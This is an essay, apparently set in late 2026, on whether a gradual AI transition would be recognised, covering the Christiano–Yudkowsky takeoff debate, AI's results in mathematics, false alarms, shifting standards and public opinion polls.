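Alexander separates what AI will be able to do from what people will use it for. Once AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs, he gives only an even chance that it will be doing half of them within ten years. Companies would first have to adapt it to their work and deal with regulation. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after becoming useful in them.

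## What a gradual transition looks like and why it can go unrecognised

People living through a transition may find it hard to say when it happened, even though forecasts give dates. In chess, people and machines each won some of the games for about ten years before the machines were clearly better. Long before there was much evidence about AI in general, researchers argued over whether it would overtake people gradually or in sudden jumps.

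### Gradual improvement and sudden effects

The best-known argument for gradual change is Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, points out that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to figure out than the thing itself. So if many people are trying to build an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly weaker one first. The weaker one would still be very useful, so it would already be changing the world when the stronger one arrived.

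Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy, which doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double within some four-year period before it ever doubles within one year. That would mean growth of about 19% a year for four years, compared with roughly 3% now, so people would have some warning.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that powerful technologies have precursors but denied that a nearly finished technology has nearly the same effect as a finished one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but none of these was a slightly slower powered aeroplane. Similarly, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, physicists had a pile of uranium that could almost sustain one.

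The reactor is an example of a smooth change with an abrupt effect. Suppose each generation of neutrons is 0.99 times the size of the one before. After 1,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons will have dwindled to practically none. If the factor is 1.01 instead, they will have grown to about 21 million.

Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as people, but they can't build even a primitive spaceship. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies deliberately work on whatever makes AI useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Sales leap from almost nothing to millions once it sets one up, but only because it had missed something obvious. Companies competing to sell AI should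 miss fewer obvious improvements. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

AI's progress in mathematics supports parts of both arguments. Its solutions to important open problems had precursors. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that in 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of simple sums, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 that test was easy for OpenAI's best model, which also scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In 2025 AI won contest medals and solved minor open problems. But a mathematician who cared only about important open problems would have seen AI go from being no use to producing hundreds of solutions between May and October 2026.

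Steady progress can look sudden to someone counting solved problems. Suppose AI has a 0.01% chance of solving each of 4,000 open problems, and that chance grows tenfold every six months. At first it will probably solve none, since the expected number is 0.4. It will solve about 4 after six months, 40 after a year and 400 after eighteen months. Although the growth rate never changes, about 90% of the solutions come in the last six months.

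The economic prediction remains untested, because world output has not yet doubled within a four-year or a one-year period. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends human civilisation, so ordinary growth isn't evidence against his view either.

### Five stages

A gradual transition can be divided into the five rough stages below. They are a synthesis of evidence from many fields, not an established scheme, and each field's placement is a judgement about its state in late 2026.

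| Stage | Field | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps | Long office projects | AI drafts much of the work, but someone has to find and fix its mistakes |
| AI is faster | Programming | Engineers hand over tasks they could do themselves |
| AI does work nobody would have staffed | Searching software for security flaws | AI checks far more code than anyone would pay people to read |
| AI finds what specialists had failed to find | Mathematics | AI solves problems that people had worked on for decades |
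| AI's answers outrun human understanding | Chess | Champions can't fully explain the best programs' moves |

The third stage, in which AI does work that no one was doing, is the easiest to overlook because nobody loses a match or a job. Mathematics went through this stage too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that many open problems had gone years without anyone directly tackling them, so AI's first solutions could look like finishing work people had left undone rather than surpassing them.

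The stages overlap, and a field may move from one to another. Mathematics has already produced results that belong in the last stage, at least for now. James Maynard thinks nobody yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. People are trying to catch up, and in November Quanta Magazine described mathematicians racing to simplify AI proofs.

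Alberto expects mathematicians to fail to keep up with AI, because chess and Go players learned a lot from it and still fell further behind. But mathematicians have an advantage over chess players. A chess program gives a move and a score, while a proof contains every step of the argument, even if it takes years to read.

### Fields that change at different times

Most people judge AI by what it does for them, and it may still be at the first stage in their own work long after it has passed experts elsewhere. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of about 1,000 registered American voters from around the start of March 2026. In the poll, 53% expected AI to change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, and the same share said it was not very useful or not useful at all in their own daily lives.

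The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the same unevenness in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He thinks the singularity, a period in which AI advances too fast for people to predict or control, has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

The number theorist Andrew Granville thinks mathematics is easy for AI because people can tell a computer exactly what the goal is. A request for a beautiful poem is much vaguer, he says in Standart's *AI реши задача на хилядолетието с награда за 1 милион долара*. If he is right, AI will surpass people last in the fields where good work is hardest to define, and people in those fields will also have the most room to argue about whether it has.

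### Unclear credit

When a person and an AI system produce something together, observers can credit whichever they prefer. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere* noted that it wasn't clear at first how much Alpöge and Claude had each contributed to the Riemann proof. With Navier–Stokes, people initially credited the wrong company, and Fortune (2026) had to correct the story that an Anthropic model had solved it.

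The proof that non-sofic groups exist relied on techniques that Andreas Thom had developed with Gábor Kun. Thom (2026) explains in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that specialists had considered other approaches more promising, including one based on quantum games. He had also spent months discussing the techniques with ChatGPT, and he asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data or been available to the model while it worked. An OpenAI researcher replied that this "did not happen" but gave no evidence.

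Thom accepts that his techniques were public, so the model's use of them doesn't prove anything. But outsiders can't tell whether the model chose an unfashionable approach by itself or whether a person had, in effect, guided it there. If it chose the approach itself, it found something that specialists had overlooked, but if it was guided, it may only have finished a specialist's work faster.

### Abilities nobody has asked for

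AI can become better than people at a task before anyone thinks to try it on that task. Two public models could prove the non-sofic result once people asked them to. Mowshowitz calls this a "mathematical proofs overhang", meaning a stock of results that existing models could already produce. The Jacobian counterexample also began with a simple request, and Alpöge thanked a friend for asking about the problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Fable worked on it during the football World Cup final on 19 July.

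OpenAI's first major result may also have been an unelicited ability. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, reports that a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Hoel argues that OpenAI's announcement needed a control, because showing that a new model is more capable requires showing that older models fail when given the same chance. Otherwise the success might come from more searching, a better prompt or a problem that happens to be easy for AI.

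The reproduction isn't a clean test either, because people already knew the conjecture was false. Erdős had believed it was true, and his authority may have kept others from looking for a counterexample. A better test would give both models the same long list of problems and the same number of attempts, with no hints about the answers.

These overhangs count slightly against Christiano's argument, since he expected competition to leave few easy gains. But he meant profitable gains, and there is little money in finding non-sofic groups. AI companies also keep their strongest models private for months, so even people who test every public model are behind on what AI can do.

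### False alarms

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, pointed out that the model had only found previously published solutions. The unit distance result was real, and stephenvantran (2026) notes that Bloom was later one of nine mathematicians who checked and explained it.

In October 2024, a similar story had spread that an AI model from Meta had solved an "impossible" problem about whether certain changing systems stay stable. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* explains that the model found the functions needed to prove stability in 10.1% of randomly generated cases, compared with 2.1% for earlier methods, and had a lot of human help. By June 2026, journal editors were complaining about a flood of AI papers with plausible but incorrect proofs, according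 to The New York Times' *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (2026). Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* quotes Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, warning that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

After enough false alarms, people can reasonably ignore the next announcement. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 announced breakthroughs are real, and that an expert endorses 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. The expert will endorse 45 real breakthroughs and about 48 false ones, so an endorsed claim has roughly an even chance of being real. If a second, equally accurate expert independently endorses the claim, the chance rises to about 94%.

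These numbers are invented, but they show why a few good referees, or a formal proof, can outweigh a terrible record. Someone who sees only the headline and doesn't hear about the checks still has good reason to think the claim is 95% likely to be wrong.

### Standards that change once AI meets them

People have long complained that others stop counting something as AI once a computer can do it, which is usually called the AI effect. There were plenty of possible examples in 2026. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying the Jacobian counterexample was "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do". *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, published in Gary Marcus's newsletter in May, denies that such results make models "smarter" than mathematicians. Collas (2026),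 in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and says the real product is human understanding.

Aaronson is tired of what he calls a "neverending shell game". Each time AI does something dramatic, he says, people claim nobody doubted it could, and promise to reconsider only when it does something else. He remembers that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have treated AI solutions to Millennium Prize problems as a reason to panic.

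Some changes of standard are justified, though, as Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). People are unsure how hard each task is for a machine, so AI's first impressive achievements will tend to be on the tasks whose difficulty people overestimated most. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a computer could play great chess without much general intelligence.

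This argument gets weaker as AI solves more problems. If AI had solved only one of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, that problem might have been unusually easy. But by one ranking, AI solved 90 of them in the October release, and mathematicians are unlikely to have misjudged the difficulty of all 90.

It also matters whether a standard is new. William Thurston argued in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding, so Collas didn't invent this standard to exclude AI. Blumberg discounted the Jacobian result on the grounds that a machine can easily check many polynomials and that a single counterexample explains very little. These objections don't apply to the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

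Aaronson is sure that if someone had sent the latest news back twenty years, he would have called it the beginning of a singularity. It is hard to know what one would have thought in 2006, but one can run a crude version of this test on AI models, because they are trained mostly on older text. Mowshowitz reports that someone showed Fable the ten problems OpenAI had solved in August and asked what process had produced the list. Its top guess was that the list came from a fictional scenario about superhuman AI mathematics. But Fable also called it the most important day in mathematics, which the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman dismissed as hyperbole.

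Written forecasts are better evidence. Researchers and forecasters had predicted that AI would first solve a Millennium-type problem in the 2030s or later, so few of them can say they expected it in 2026.

### News that few people can judge

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) suggested that 6 October might be remembered as one of the most consequential days in the history of mathematics. Most people heard nothing about the results. Mowshowitz quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who reproduced a front page of The New York Times to show that it didn't mention them.

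The press covered the release, but not very prominently. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* described it the next day and recalled the Navier–Stokes announcement in September. A researcher had quit Anthropic over safety concerns on the day of that announcement, and within hours the fear that AI could destroy humanity had overshadowed the proof.

One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz compares the October release to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet newspapers gave its 1957 launch a few paragraphs at the side of the page, then a banner headline two days later, after they saw how strongly Americans had reacted. Editors who can't judge a result themselves have to rely on other people's reactions, and few of their readers were interested in the zeros of the zeta function.

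A fast pace can also make each result seem less important. An OpenAI employee known as roon wondered whether people would remember the October release, because when progress is rapid, each achievement soon looks small. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was the most celebrated result of that release, and the full Riemann hypothesis superseded it six weeks later.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

People may also notice the evidence and still not act on it. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had acted independently, only about 2% of groups (0.25³) would have done nothing.

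Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student checked how the others were reacting, and the others were all trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody feels foolish about leaving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI would show many signs of progress but never give an unmistakable warning, because people could always dispute what any particular advance meant. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

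Yudkowsky also predicted that, near the end, a sudden flood of papers might show AI meeting fundamental challenges faster and faster. Some sceptics would then say that human-level AI was perhaps fifteen years away, and others would still disagree. This fits 2026 fairly well. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day, Aaronson publicly admitted that he had been wrong, and people kept arguing.

He seems to have been too pessimistic about embarrassment, though. By autumn 2026 people could say without looking foolish that AI might soon surpass them, and even the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A commenter on the essay noted that people obey fire alarms partly because schools train them to, and suggested that governments and companies could likewise agree in advance what they will do when AI reaches a particular milestone. The milestone could be somewhat arbitrary, as long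 as everyone knew about it.

### What an acceleration feels like from inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the minds can't tell. At a thousand times the original speed, they would live through a year in less than nine hours of outside time, but it would still feel like a year. If they looked out at the real world, it would seem to have slowed down.

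People outside would see the virtual society speed up until they could no longer follow it. They could record it and play it back slowly, but they would fall further behind. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so an advanced society that stored information efficiently might look like that from outside. In that case, neither the people outside nor those inside would experience an intelligence explosion.

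Hutter calls these scenarios caricatures, and the first doesn't describe AI companies in 2026. Their staff still think at human speed while their tools get faster, so they can notice the difference. A weaker version of his argument may still apply, because people tend to compare this month's AI with last month's. If their expectations rise as quickly as its abilities, no single month will seem extraordinary. His point about outsiders seems closer to what has happened, since the first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines of code and would have been little better than noise to almost any human reader.

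He also considers a less strange possibility, that intelligence has an upper limit and people aren't far below it. Outsiders could then understand the recordings by slowing them down. He doubts that people are so close to the limit, but can't rule it out.

### Who failed to notice

The specialists most affected by a gradual transition sometimes recognise it. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) says it became clear from about mid-May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence. Mathematicians noticed almost immediately, and by September Fields medallists were publishing open letters about it.

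But mathematicians had unusual advantages in noticing the change. They already had lists of important open problems, knew how long people had failed to solve them, and could check many of the answers by computer. A hospital or a law firm has no list of cases that nobody can solve, so its staff might take much longer to notice that AI had become better than they were. Even mathematicians recognised the change only as it happened. In January, Daniel Litt still put AI at contest level.

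The wider public noticed the speed of progress. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. By October, 64% thought it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

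People were much less sure what AI could do. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports a mid-July poll of 1,110 Americans, in which 33% said AI could think better than the average person and 29% said worse. They were similarly divided when comparing it with the average college professor (30% better, 29% worse) and with people on questions that require complex reasoning (33% better, 28% worse). Those who used AI a lot rated it more highly, perhaps because they had seen more of what it can do, or because people who think well of it use it more.

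In another survey from July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Some may have meant that AI can't do anything new. But the statement is also partly true of a model that proves a famous conjecture when asked, so it is a poor measure of whether people have noticed the transition.

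Awareness of AI also varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) covers 37 countries. More than half of adults in Japan and Germany had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 4% in Bangladesh. The share had grown in 11 of the 25 countries that Pew had also surveyed in 2025.

None of these polls included a question about mathematics, and most predate the August results. They suggest that many people knew AI was changing quickly but not that it had started to outdo experts. Asking people whether AI had ever solved a problem that no person had been able to solve would be a much better test.

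### Announcing a crossing too early

People can also declare a transition before it has happened. On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) reply that the term means machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and keeps improving itself. They say today's models do neither, since a model can't change its own internal settings while it runs and people have to organise the training of the next one. They also deny that there is a single scale of intelligence on which AI could pass people.

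Riemer and Peter are right that AI's abilities don't fall on a single scale, since the same models can prove famous theorems and fail at ordinary office projects. But they seem to understate how much AI contributes to its own improvement. METR estimated in November that AI's help with research accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, even though people were still doing essential parts of the work. By Riemer and Peter's definition, Altman spoke too soon. Aaronson's claim that a singularity has started is easier to defend because he mainly means that AI has now done things people once agreed to treat as warnings.

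Premature announcements can cause practical harm. A hospital that had believed Geoffrey Hinton in 2016 and stopped training radiologists would now be short of them. False announcements also make people less likely to believe true ones, as the Erdős claims of October 2025 may have done. But waiting for certainty can be harmful too, because laws and training programmes take years to change, while AI went from contest mathematics to a Millennium Prize problem in about eight months.

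It helps to specify what AI has become better at, and than whom. It is much safer to say that, by late 2026, AI was solving well-known open problems faster than all the world's mathematicians working without it, than to say broadly that AI has passed mathematicians. People still seem to be better at choosing which questions to ask.
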